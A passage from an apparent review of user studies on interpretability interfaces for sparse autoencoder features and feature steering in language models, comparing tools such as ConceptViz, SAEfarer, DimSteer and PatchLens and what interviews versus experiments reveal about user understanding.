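The limit of eight features per token can make a small change look like a large one. Suppose a feature has a value of 1.9 in the full article and is the eighth strongest at its token. In the snippet its value is still 1.9, but another feature has risen past it to 2.0. The SAE now sets the first feature to zero, and the test box shows no activation.

Some of the students' doubts about the SAE came from features whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with test cases. Missing context may partly explain why they couldn't. A test box could avoid this problem by loading the full article for the user to edit.

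### Steering for people without technical training

ConceptViz and SAEfarer are for people who already know what an SAE is. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to make features usable by people without that knowledge. Its interface lets users strengthen or weaken features in Llama 3.1 8B during a conversation instead of describing what they want in a prompt.

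The designers tested the interface with users during development and again when it was finished. They found that lay people got the most value from giving the model a persona for a particular purpose, so they built the interface around this use. The research also covered how to represent features, how to help people learn what steering does, and how to help those who don't know where to start. The abstract gives no participant numbers or measures of understanding, so these findings are more useful as design advice than as evidence of comprehension.

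The designers say that existing interfaces overwhelm people with an empty prompt box and a huge choice of features. Their interface has simpler controls and shows responses side by side so that people can see what changed. This comparison could help someone learn what a feature does to the output, but it wouldn't show what activates the feature. Liu and colleagues found that a feature's triggers and effects often differ.

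A related experiment supports offering people a few choices. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had a model write several versions of a text, found the main ways its internal activity varied between them, and turned one to three of these into sliders. Another model names the sliders and may name them badly, a problem they share with SAE features. Each slider therefore comes with sample text from both ends, and users can highlight what changed in the draft.

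Sixteen people used both this tool and a prompt-only version. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and felt about equally successful with both. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. People can apparently recognise a useful direction they would not have named, which is a reason to show them features instead of making them search. The study measured how people felt about the writing task, but not whether they could predict what a slider would do.

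### Habits that recur across tools

People often checked written descriptions against examples when they could. ConceptViz encourages this with its matrix, while SAEfarer shows examples without labels, so its users largely have to rely on the examples. Labarta and colleagues observed the habit more directly in eight machine learning researchers and engineers who thought aloud while investigating errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool listed the SAE features behind each prediction, with descriptions and example images. Seven of the eight valued the images, and four called the descriptions confusing.

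Checking a label against examples doesn't help when the examples are as one-sided as the ten recipes, so people also have to try their own texts. The studies suggest that many users want to do this. ConceptViz's users praised the view for custom text, and SAEfarer's users tried to reproduce activations even when the tool made it difficult.

The clearest figures come from a study of PatchLens, a tool that doesn't use SAE features. It shows which words a model's internal activity is closest to at each layer, and lets people copy activity from one prompt into another to see how the answer changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool with Transformer Explainer, an interactive introduction to how language models work, in 61 non-experts. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with only 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer,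 which also accepts custom text. Whether people experiment therefore seems to depend heavily on the tool and on what it gives them to do.

Writing a text to try on a model is easier than writing an informative one. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students examined a model's intermediate predictions. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting with their own prompts, but they struggled to design tests that would show whether it held more generally. One student produced so many graphs that there wasn't time to look at them all. The user in ConceptViz's second worked example chose more informative texts. A feature activated on Harry Potter, so the user tried Hercules and Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, and neither activated it. These are good comparisons because they are also famous heroes.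 Neither ConceptViz's study nor SAEfarer's reports how often participants chose texts like these.

The heroes example also shows why people want to see several features at once. The user had started with a different feature, labelled as responding to superheroes, and selected names such as "Superman" and "Batman" to find other features that activate on them, one of which was the Harry Potter feature. Either feature could have been labelled "heroes" if seen alone, but comparing them led the user to conclude that the original feature was about heroes in general and the other about entertainment franchises.

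SAEfarer shows one feature at a time. Most of its users wanted to see every feature that activates on a given text, while others asked for groups of features that activate together or a way to search by token. Marcílio-Jr and Eler similarly complain that common ways of finding features, such as ranking them by frequency or looking for neighbours of a known one, give people little help with seeing whole families of features or spotting unusual ones.

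A habit may also come from the tool rather than the person. When Labarta and colleagues let eight participants change features, seven tried switching off suspicious ones and only two tried strengthening helpful ones. The tool ranked features by how much they contributed to the wrong prediction, so the most suspicious ones were at the top. They suspect that this order encouraged people to switch features off.

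### What interviews and experiments can each detect

Interviews can uncover problems that nobody thought to measure. A prediction test for SAEfarer would probably have used its snippets unchanged, and low scores would have shown only that people struggled. The interviews also showed why they struggled and suggested a fix. In interviews, people can also explain what they were trying to do, which matters when the tool didn't let them do it.

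Comments recorded during a task can reveal misunderstandings even when every participant succeeds. All eight participants in Labarta and colleagues' study corrected both kinds of error they were given. In one task, CLIP had read text written on an image instead of recognising the object. One participant fixed this on the fourth attempt without noticing that the text was the problem or finding the feature responsible. The steering slider multiplied a feature's activation by 1 + m, so moving m to −1 switched the feature off and moving it to 1 doubled its activation. Only one participant understood this; most of the others thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and one compared it to further training.

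The students who used ConceptViz could have given the same ratings even if many of them had misunderstood the features they chose, because people can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. Li and colleagues could have tested their understanding by asking each student to predict which of several new texts would activate the chosen feature, then running the texts through the model.

Experiments are also better at showing what caused a change. Before steering, two of the eight CLIP participants expressed strong trust, both because the explanations seemed plausible. After steering, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded. Steering may have caused this change, but everyone examined the explanations first and steered afterwards, so practice with the tool could also have contributed, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Separating the two effects would require a comparison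 group that spent the same time with the tool but did not steer.

An experiment can miss a difference if it measures the wrong thing or has too few people. The knowledge test Lincroft and colleagues used to compare PatchLens with Transformer Explainer gave no clear result, even though the two groups behaved very differently. They think this may reflect what the test measured. Writing prompts may also have taught people little. The records of what people typed can't settle this, because they show that someone ran a test but not what they concluded.
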